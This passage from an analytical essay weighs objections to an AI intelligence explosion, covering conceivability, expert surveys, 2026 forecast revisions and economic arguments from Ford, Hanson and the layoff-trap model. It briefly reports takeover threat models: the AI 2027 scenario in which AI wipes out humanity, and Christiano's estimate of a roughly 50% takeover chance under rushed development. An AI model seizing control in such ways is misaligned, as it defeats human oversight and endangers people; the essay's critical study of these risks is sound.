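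So the starting figure matters a great deal, and calling the claim "extraordinary" doesn't settle it. The figure should be very low for Bostrom's 18 months and a good deal higher for Chalmers's version, which allows decades between human-level AI and superintelligence. Anyone who accepts Hanson's history of two earlier jumps will raise it further. Thorstad has other reasons for doubt, above all that good ideas become harder to find, and these are stronger than the general principle. But he goes too far when he writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) have since published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of machine learning, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The involvement of such prominent researchers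 makes the hypothesis controversial, though it doesn't show that the hypothesis is true.

### From conceivable to probable

Pinker's "likely or even possible" runs several steps together. It helps to separate them, because something can pass one and fail the next.

| Level | What it takes | An example that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | Someone can picture it and notices no contradiction | An exception to the Riemann hypothesis |
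| Logically possible | There really is no contradiction | A spaceship that outruns light |
| Physically possible | The laws of nature allow it | Landing people on a planet of another star this century |
| Feasible | People could do it with means they have or could get in time | A mile-high building |
| Probable | It is likely to happen | – |

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain mathematical function equals zero. For more than 160 years mathematicians could picture a computer finding an exception, and they still can, just as clearly. But no exception exists, because Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*.

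Philosophers argue mostly about the first of these gaps. Stephen Yablo (1993), in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?*, holds that imagining a situation in which something is true gives a fallible reason to think it possible. Chalmers (2002), in *Does Conceivability Entail Possibility?*, argues for a stronger link, but only for what a perfect reasoner would still find conceivable after unlimited reflection. Peter van Inwagen (1998), in *Modal Epistemology*, trusts our judgement of what is possible on everyday matters, such as whether a table could have stood somewhere else, but not on remote ones. People who think they can imagine transparent iron, for instance, are picturing a see-through object that they call iron, without having worked out how iron atoms could let light through.

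None of these philosophers thinks that conceiving of something makes it likely, so none of their views supports predicting a singularity just because we can imagine one. A film about a machine that becomes a god overnight is like van Inwagen's example of transparent iron, because it leaves out how the machine does it. Good's feedback loop, Chalmers's premises and Ord's equations are attempts to supply that missing explanation.

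Most of Pinker's own examples fail late in the table. A few people have flown jet-packs, but the machines are loud and dangerous and soon run out of fuel. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is just over half a mile tall, and nobody has built a tower twice as high, mainly because the extra floors wouldn't pay for themselves. A lack of buyers held these ideas back more than physics did. AI has buyers, at least for now, so this explanation doesn't apply well to it. A vivid description of a singularity doesn't help answer the open questions, which are whether machines can improve themselves faster than the work gets harder (feasibility) and whether people will let them (probability).

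### What imagining does to people's estimates

Psychologists have shown that people do make the mistake Pinker warns about. John Carroll (1978) reports in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* that, before the 1976 US presidential election, he had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group then gave Carter a better chance than the second did, though neither had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll got a similar result with college football. People who had imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's team were more inclined to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game than people who had imagined a bad one, again without learning anything new about the team.

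Added detail has a similar effect, and here the mistake is easier to prove. Two things can't both happen more often than one of them happens, so adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, put questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though this event required an invasion as well.

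Students made the same error about a flood. They estimated a 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people within the year, and a 3.1% chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The earthquake makes the flood easier to picture by giving it a cause.

This objection is a good reason to be careful with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in April 2025. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* (2026) summarizes the scenario as one in which AI learns to write code without help, becomes superintelligent later in 2027, and in one version wipes out humanity by the start of the next decade. A reader who finds it convincing should ask how much the plot, rather than the evidence, persuaded them.

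Difficulty imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness. Students who had to imagine catching it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who had to imagine vague symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Vinge's science-fiction writers found that they couldn't picture what lay beyond superhuman intelligence. People who dismiss a singularity because they can't imagine living through one are making the reverse of the mistake Pinker describes.

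### Whom the objection defeats

The objection works against anyone who concludes that a singularity will probably happen because they can imagine it clearly. That includes a fair amount of popular writing, but not the best arguments for a singularity. Chalmers gives separate reasons for each of his premises, and Kurzweil's curve for the price of computation rests on measurements. Critics can attack both, as Thorstad and Nordmann do, but they need arguments about growth and difficulty, and the fact that somebody once imagined jet-packs isn't such an argument.

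Pinker's list also leaves out the visions that came true. Writers imagined journeys to the Moon, pocket telephones, video calls and computers that hold a conversation, and all of those arrived. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Pinker could have found five failures just as easily whether 95% of confident visions failed or only 20% did. To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to choose a list of visions before knowing how they turned out, then count both the successes and the failures.

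Correct predictions are hard to count because many predictions are so loosely worded that a lenient judge and a strict one would score them differently. In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own predictions at 86% correct, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

### Multiplying along a chain

A sceptic can use arithmetic to show how added detail makes a singularity less likely. Suppose a singularity needs four things to happen: AI takes over AI research, progress speeds up as a result, the speed-up lasts long enough for AI to far surpass people, and chips and electricity don't run out first. If each has a generous 70% chance and the four are independent, a singularity is unlikely even though each step is likely, because the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

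But the steps probably aren't independent, because all four depend on how hard it is to find better ways of building AI, which is unknown. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is fairly easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 45% chance. Every step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now half of 0.95⁴ plus half of 0.45⁴. That comes to 43%, nearly double the 24% for independent steps.

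Dependence between the steps can also lower the total. If very fast progress used up the supply of chips, the last step might have only a 40% chance once the first three had happened, and the total would fall to 14%. If we know only that each of the four steps has a 70% chance, the total could be anywhere from zero to 70%. It is 70% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if at least one step fails in every case, which is possible because the four 30% chances of failure add up to more than 100%.

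The correct method is to give each step its probability *on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened*, and people find this hard. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver, in *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, divided Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six hurdles, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles that most experts expected to stop him is likely to clear the fifth, so Silver should have given the later hurdles much more than 50%. Dividing the path into more steps also makes it easy to get a small number, since ten steps at 90% each come to 35%.

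Researchers can ask forecasters for the conditional probability directly. METR (2025), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, did this in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate how likely it was that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. Asking the question this way separates disagreement about when AI will match researchers from disagreement about what happens next.

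### What researchers told the surveys

The best-known figures on an intelligence explosion come from a survey in 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Some of them judged how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct":

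| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of them therefore leaned against the argument and 29% leaned towards it. The wording makes these answers hard to interpret. As printed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A respondent who thinks this possible but improbable could still call the argument correct. The question mixes up possibility and probability, which Pinker distinguishes in his objection.

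Other questions in the survey avoid the problem because they concern the period after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of that point. The median chance of a dramatic rise in the pace of technology worldwide was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. So the typical researcher expected technology to accelerate, but probably not suddenly.

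The group repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers answered. The median answers about what would follow high-level machine intelligence hardly changed. But the date by which the researchers gave it even odds of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, apparently because of the progress made in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released.

Those dates depend heavily on how the question is asked, though, so they are only a rough indication of respondents' mood. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, the answers implied even odds after 34 years. When they asked for the year in which the chance would reach a certain level, the answers implied even odds after 17 years. They also asked another group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which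 sounds like nearly the same question, and got 2116.

Some of the forecasts in the two surveys are now old enough to score.

| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Robots were still far slower in 2022 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a student mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Reached by 2026 |
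| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Reached by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |

The researchers expected machines to master laundry too soon and mathematics decades too late, and AI research is much more like mathematics than like laundry. In 2016 the median estimates for when machines could take over the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to 124 years among those who had studied in North America, and these now look much too long. These errors show that a cautious expert forecast about AI isn't automatically the safe one to rely on. They don't show that the same people are wrong about an intelligence explosion, because nobody can check a forecast about what follows high-level machine intelligence until it exists.

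Some of the reasoning behind such answers appears in more recent interviews with 25 researchers, which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though they differed widely on its date and speed. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 placed automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

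These proportions can't be generalized to the field as a whole, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people whom they found partly by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", partly at workshops on related subjects, and partly through recommendations. The split between companies and universities could reflect better information or self-interest, since company researchers see the newest systems first but also have careers and stock that depend on those systems mattering.

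The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel that reports every month. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, its members include leading AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and one round of questions was about whether AI-driven research will lead to an explosion of capabilities. An earlier result from the panel shows how a published probability can mislead. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. The 23% was actually the average expert's estimate of the share of the panel who would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened. An expert could be sure that progress would be slow and still expect about a quarter of the panel to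 call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after readers complained.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published its estimates often enough for outsiders to follow how they change. Its scenario *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the year of superintelligence, although its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has said that the team expected it somewhat later even at the time of publication. By the end of 2025 the group thought progress was slower than in the scenario, and The Independent reported a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*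 and wrote that they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later they changed their minds sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. This is, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028.

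These are the group's own judgements, reached after comparing several methods. Some methods extend a recent trend, such as how much faster Anthropic's staff believe AI makes them, or what share of the company's research tasks AI can do. These give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Another method takes the group's existing computer model and keeps only the simulated futures in which AI is already speeding up progress as much as METR's latest report implies. Its median date is February 2027.

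METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group sees this as a reason to doubt the model, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were as low as 1.3. AI's contribution would then be about 1.2, which one of the group's own calculations assumes for May, and the mismatch with the forecast would be much smaller.

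Success at short-range forecasting doesn't settle who is right, because people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what the scores will lead to. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey were about right on AI test scores and too low on companies' revenue. Their median date for human-level AI was early, at 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared participants who expected it by 2030 with those who expected it later and found that the two groups had predicted 2025 about equally well.

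Others who take the danger as seriously gave lower numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks much of the sudden revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the speed-up for months. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, estimated the danger itself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they won't, so this is not his forecast.

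These warnings aren't independent, because the same METR report prompted many of the revisions, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people giving the warnings as a small world. If the report is wrong, many of the revisions are wrong too, just as the four steps in the worked example can fail together. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the report, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR was estimating something that had already happened, so Pinker's complaint that people mistake what they can imagine for evidence doesn't apply here. But outsiders can't check the estimate, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

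## The argument that mass automation would end the incentive to build better machines

During the 2008–2009 recession, Martin Ford, who ran a software company, set out an economic objection to a singularity in a book about automation and jobs. He accepts that machines will keep improving and may one day be truly intelligent. But he doubts that anyone would pay for the last and most expensive stages of their development once consumers had lost their jobs to machines.

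### Ford's technology paradox

Ford (2009), in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, compares the problem to time travel. Someone who goes back and stops their parents from meeting would never be born, and so could never make the trip. Ford thinks technology could undermine itself in a similar way, and he calls this the technology paradox. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Truly intelligent machines, and other technologies on that scale, will need trillions of dollars of investment.
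2. In a free market, investors will put up that money only if they expect a strong market for the result.
3. Machines that can do a large share of routine jobs are easier to build, so they will come first.
4. When those machines have permanently replaced huge numbers of workers, and the rest fear they will be next, consumer demand will fall steeply.
5. Technological progress could therefore slow dramatically, or even stop, before it reaches its most advanced stage.

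The argument requires the job losses to be permanent, because people who soon find other work go on spending. Ford assumes that machines take perhaps 40% or 50% of the jobs of "average" people, who make up at least 50 to 60% of the workforce, and that the people who lose these jobs cannot find new ones. That comes to between a fifth and a third of all jobs. Demand falls further because people who fear losing their jobs start saving while they still have them.

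Ford's warning is also conditional. He says technology could kill itself off "if our economic model is not adapted to the new reality", and he wants governments to adapt it by taxing the gains from automation and paying most of the population a supplementary income. A government that did this would remove the obstacle to building better machines. The paradox would therefore protect us from dangerous AI only if there were a long slump that no government managed to end.

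Ford admits that his ideas are a hypothesis with little evidence so far. He writes that it is "quite easy to imagine" progress halting in this way, but as Pinker argues with the example of jet-packs, being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely.

### Which machines come first

The premise that routine jobs would go first seemed safe in 2009 but has held up badly. Ford wrote in reply to a critic that year that theoretical physicists would still have jobs after machines took over most routine work. By the end of 2026, AI had solved long-standing research problems in mathematics, while people still drove most of the lorries and served in most of the shops. Investors have also already spent a good part of the money. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) put that year's AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of US output, when unemployment was only 4.28%. If AI learns to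 do advanced research before it can do most ordinary jobs, the most advanced stage may arrive while consumers still have their wages.

Ford's book also contains a prediction that conflicts with the paradox, in which a slump cuts off the money for AI. About ten pages earlier, he lists signs that his theory is coming true, and one is that weak consumer spending pushes investment towards labour-saving technology. He thinks most businesses would hold back on new equipment, but money might flow to start-ups working on robotics and artificial intelligence because their products cut costs immediately.

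The two passages could both be true if they were about different kinds of AI, and that was a reasonable view in 2009. Ford distinguishes narrow AI, which does one kind of task well, such as landing an airliner, from strong AI, which could reason as well as a person. He expected commercial money to go mainly to narrow AI. In a slump, businesses could then fund automatic cashiers while research on thinking machines ran out of money.

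But the two kinds of AI did not stay separate. The general-purpose models that companies sell for office work also write code, prove theorems and help with AI research. When an insurer pays for a model to replace its claims staff, it also helps fund the next, more capable model. This seems to me the weakest point in the paradox, because Ford expects a slump to encourage the same investment that he needs it to stop.

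### Hanson's reply and Ford's answer

Robin Hanson reviewed the book on his blog in 2009 and called it bad. He agreed with Ford that machines could eventually do almost every job for less than a person needs to live on, and that most economists were wrong to ignore the possibility, but he disagreed with him about what would happen to the economy.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that any income workers lost would go to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, because everything an economy produces becomes income for one group or the other. Businesses could then sell to the owners instead. Ford had argued that nobody can sell 40 mobile phones to one person, however rich. Hanson replied that producers would make whatever the rich do want, and that innovation is just as feasible for luxury goods as for mass-market ones. He conceded that so much inequality might be unethical and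 might threaten political stability.

Ford answered that the size of each share matters less than the economy's total output. He asked readers to imagine a breakthrough that pushes unemployment past 15% and then past 20%. Homeowners see house prices falling, expect to lose their jobs and hoard cash. They stop paying their mortgages, reasoning that lenders can't evict everyone, and tenants stop paying rent for the same reason. A larger income for the owners of machines would not pay those mortgages. Ford emphasized speed, and noted that Hanson's own work allowed for machines to go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% within four years.

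Hanson replied that a sudden change would be disruptive but would not necessarily reduce production. Ford pointed to the recession under way at the time, in which production had fallen.

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 65 and owners 35. Workers spend 90% of their income, owners spend 40%, and businesses invest everything people save. Automation then raises potential output to 120 but cuts the workers' share to 30%.

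| | Before automation | After, if investment rises enough | After, if investment stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | 120 | 61 |
| Workers' income | 65 | 36 | 18 |
| Owners' income | 35 | 84 | 43 |
| Consumer spending | 72.5 | 66 | 33.6 |
| Investment | 27.5 | 54 | 27.5 |

Consumers spend less in both outcomes, because income has moved to people who save more of it. If businesses nearly double their investment, they make up the difference and the economy grows, as Hanson expects. If they invest no more than before, businesses can't sell everything they are able to make, so they cut production until people's savings match the investment. Production then falls to 61, and owners gain far less than their bigger share suggests. (The example leaves out governments, foreign trade and lower interest rates, all of which would soften the fall.)

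Hanson is right that automation need not shrink the economy, but it still could, as Ford argues, even if the owners' share rises. The outcome depends on investment. If businesses invest the extra money in AI, the paradox fails because the economy avoids a slump and the machines get built.

### Who else could pay

Ford would not expect investment to fill the gap, because he thinks every kind of spending depends on consumers. In a footnote, he argues that businesses invest because they expect to sell to consumers later, that exports go to consumers abroad, and that governments spend money on services for individual people. If he is right, no other kind of spending can replace consumer demand for long.

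This is less true of investment that cuts costs. A bakery that builds a second shop needs more customers, but a bakery that buys a machine to replace two workers only needs enough sales to earn back the machine's price. If it has just lost a fifth of its customers, it may want the machine more than before.

Companies can also pay for AI out of past profits. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the major AI companies paid for their investment almost entirely this way until late 2025, which protected them from trouble in the credit markets. That protection has since weakened, so a wave of mortgage defaults like the one Ford describes could now do more damage to AI investment. A good part of the companies' past profits came from advertising, which businesses buy to reach consumers.

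Governments can fund new technology without customers. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, because it wanted to calculate artillery tables. During the Second World War, governments paid for radar and the atomic bomb while they rationed food and petrol. Ford's footnote about services to individual people applies much better to hospitals than to missiles. He limits his premise about investors to the free market, so these cases don't refute it, but they show that technology can advance quickly when consumers are buying very little. Governments could also afford the amounts involved. For years the members of NATO aimed to spend 2% of their output on defence, the same share that AI investment took in the United States in early 2026.

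Rivalry gives companies and states a further reason to pay for better machines. A company may invest in a shrinking market to avoid losing what remains of it to a competitor. A state that fears foreign rivals, like the one Chalmers's West Point cadets described, has much the same reason to invest.

### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas start from the same worry as Ford, that workers who lose their jobs stop being customers. They use an economic model of competing companies to ask why companies that can see this coming would not hold back from automating.

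The model has N identical firms that sell to the same customers. Each firm decides what share of its tasks to hand over to AI, and four quantities determine the result:

- s is the cost saving, the wage for a task minus the cost of having AI do it.
- ℓ is the demand loss, the amount of spending that all the firms together lose when one of them automates one task.
- N is the number of firms. They share the demand loss equally, so the firm that automates a task bears only ℓ/N of it.
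- k is friction, the difficulty of fitting AI into the business. The easiest tasks come first, so when a firm has automated a share a of its tasks, the next one costs k × a to convert.

A firm keeps automating as long as the saving on the next task exceeds its own part of the lost demand plus the cost of conversion. It therefore stops at

a = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximize their combined profits, they would count the whole demand loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k, which is lower.

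Suppose the wage for a task is 1 and AI does it for 0.3, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half of their income on what these firms sell, and people who lose their jobs replace 30% of their lost income through new work or benefits. Each automated task then removes 0.7 of income and half of that, 0.35, in sales, so ℓ is 0.35. Let k be 1. The results for different numbers of firms are:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Fall in workers' income |
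|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +0.061 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | +0.046 | 36.8% |
| 7 | 65% | +0.016 | 45.5% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

A single firm bears the whole demand loss from its automation, so it automates only 35% of its tasks, the level that maximizes its profit. With very many firms, each bears almost none of the loss it causes, so it automates 70% of its tasks. Averaged over all its tasks, each firm then saves 0.49 in labour costs, pays 0.245 for conversion and loses 0.245 in sales. Its profit is the same as if no firm had automated, but workers have lost almost half their income.

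A firm that keeps its workers still loses the sales that disappear when its rivals lay people off, and it also gives up the saving of 0.7 per task. Each firm therefore does better by automating, whatever the others do, even if they all foresee the lost sales. A promise not to automate doesn't change this if firms are free to break it.

In the model, demand falls as Ford expects, but each firm still has a private reason to buy AI, so the incentive does not vanish with demand as he argues. At a price of 0.3 per automated task, the companies that sell the AI take in twice as much when firms automate 70% of their tasks as when they automate 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a person does. Each firm then automates even more, hoping to take customers from its rivals, though these gains cancel out when every firm does the same. Firms therefore have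 a reason to want better machines as well as more of them, even while their customers are getting poorer.

Ford's argument is stronger when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose there is no friction and AI costs 0.8 per task, so that it saves only 0.2 while demand still falls by 0.35. With two or more firms, each replaces its entire workforce and makes 0.15 less profit per task than before. Firms that keep losing profit may eventually close, and closed firms don't buy AI. But as the cost of AI falls, the saving comes to exceed the loss in demand.

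The model can't settle Ford's question because it contains no investment in new AI. The technology appears, and firms decide once how much of it to use. The paper suggests that adding AI development to the model might make the problem worse, since firms racing to automate could invest too much in AI that replaces workers. That would also count against Ford, but the paper does not work it out.

The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on what the firms sell, which leaves out Hanson's main point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add owners' spending in an extension and find that it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it under realistic assumptions. In the worked example, if we ignore the cost of conversion, demand stops falling once owners spend half their profits on the firms' products, the same share that workers spend. Real owners probably spend much less, but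 the result depends heavily on how much less.

### The "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

A few days before the layoff-trap paper appeared, a story about the same process had alarmed investors. *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), by the investment analysts Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and American shares have lost 38% of their value since October 2026. The essay presents this as a scenario, not a prediction, but shares in several of the companies it named fell within days. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, suspected that traders had frightened each other, since the essay contained no real news.

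In the scenario, AI improves and companies lay off office workers. Those workers spend less, so companies that sell to them earn less and buy more AI to protect their profits. The essay calls this a loop "with no natural brake". Many details resemble Ford's, including doubts about whether well-paid professionals can keep paying their mortgages.

Yet Citrini Research argue that falling demand doesn't slow the building of AI, because companies pay for AI with money they save on wages and so don't need growing sales. In their example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

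This is a good answer to Ford as long as there are wages left to cut. The company in the example can save at most another $70 million this way. After that, its AI budget can grow only if its sales do, and Ford's question about who will buy the products applies again.

Most economists who replied thought the slump itself was unlikely. In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), Brian Albrecht criticized the essay's notion of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. He correctly pointed out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to somebody, which was also Hanson's answer to Ford. But he was wrong to argue that consumer spending can't collapse while investment booms. In the middle column of the table on Hanson's reply, consumers spend less, businesses invest almost twice as much and the economy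 grows.

Albrecht's other main argument is that people will always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. To provide as much care as a person does in an hour, AI would have to give up coding that would take a person ten hours, while the person would give up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave the caring to people. This shows that people would have useful work, but not how much they would earn. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall, and Ford's argument requires only low wages, not unemployment.

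Citadel Securities listed what a lasting collapse in demand would require: much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of human labour, no response from governments, hardly any new investment to absorb the profits, and no limit on the supply of computing power. If that supply is limited, companies that automate quickly bid up the price of computing, and they stop replacing workers once AI costs more than a worker for a given task. The list is convincing for a permanent slump, which Ford's paradox requires. A severe slump of two or three years could happen under much weaker conditions, but it would probably delay advanced AI rather than prevent it.

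Neil Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, came closest to accepting that the danger is real. In *On that AI "doom loop"* (2026), he thinks a few technology companies could collect most of the gains and save them, which would lower demand and raise unemployment. Governments could respond by taxing those profits and spending the money, and the pandemic showed that they are willing to act on a large scale. Shah has called for a similar tax on windfall gains from AI, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026).

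Such a tax could support spending, but it might not slow automation. In the layoff-trap model, taxing a fixed percentage of profits doesn't change the automation rate, because the choice that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it. An unconditional basic income doesn't change the rate either. Only a tax on each automated task fully corrects it. In the worked example, a tax of 0.35 per task would lower the rate from 70% to 35%. The remedies that Ford and Shah prefer would therefore keep customers spending without reducing companies' incentive to buy AI.

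### Whether the slump would come in time

Ford's paradox would prevent an intelligence explosion only if demand collapsed before machines could take over AI research. That is unlikely because AI research employs very few people. The leading companies have only thousands of researchers and engineers, and machines could do all of their work without noticeably affecting consumer spending. If self-improving software then needed little new hardware, it would also need much less than the trillions of dollars in Ford's first premise.

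The paradox is more of a threat to the slower kinds of explosion, in which AI has to improve chip technology or build more factories. Those would need huge investments over many years, and a long slump could interrupt them. A slump could also begin for reasons unrelated to lost jobs. If investors decided that AI companies would never earn back what they had spent, investment could stop while nearly everyone still had a job.

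## The argument that innovation is already slowing

Ford worried that nobody would pay for the most advanced machines. Other sceptics think the main problem is that people are running out of important things to invent. If they are right, technology as a whole follows a logistic curve, and we are at or past its steepest part.

### Huebner's count of inventions

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, made the boldest version of this claim in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He started from a published history of science and technology that lists 8,583 important events, kept the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, and divided each year's number by the world's population to get what he called the rate of innovation. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, this rate should keep rising, because each generation has more technology to build on.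 If there is a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve.

He found a bell curve that peaked in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people. He concluded that by 2004 technology had reached 85% of its economic limit, the point past which further advances are physically possible but not worth their cost. It would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. In 2024 the rate of innovation would drop below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate reached in the Dark Ages.

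By a rough check, that projection was probably much too low, though a strict test would require someone to extend the same list by the same standards. With 8 billion people, three events per billion is about 24 events a year. The list's standards were not very demanding, since 37 of its entries are for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. By those standards, someone could easily find 24 events a year in the early 2020s, which brought the first mRNA vaccines, the first approved gene-editing treatment and AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. The claim about the limit looks even less plausible, because if technology had reached 90% of its limit in 2018, all later inventions could add only a ninth to what already existed.

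Dividing by population causes a bigger problem. The table applies Huebner's formula to world population, then multiplies the result by population to get the total number of events.

| Year | World population | Events per billion people | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 billion | 16 | 21 |
| 1980 | 4.4 billion | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 billion | 6 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.1 billion | 3 | 23 |

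So total innovation is slightly higher in the year Huebner compares to the Dark Ages than in his peak year. The total falls after 1980 on his curve, but most of that fall is a forecast, since his data end in 2003.

The rate per person measures how inventive the average person is, but a singularity depends on how fast technology changes, and people share inventions. A vaccine works just as well in a world of 8 billion people as in one of 1 billion, and a baby born in a poor country lowers Huebner's rate without slowing any research.

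Huebner saw part of this problem, so he also measured the number of patents Americans received per capita. This rate peaked in 1916. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting* (2005), it had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. In 2019, Americans received roughly 500 patents per million people, compared with about 400 at the old peak, so this rate hasn't followed the bell curve either.

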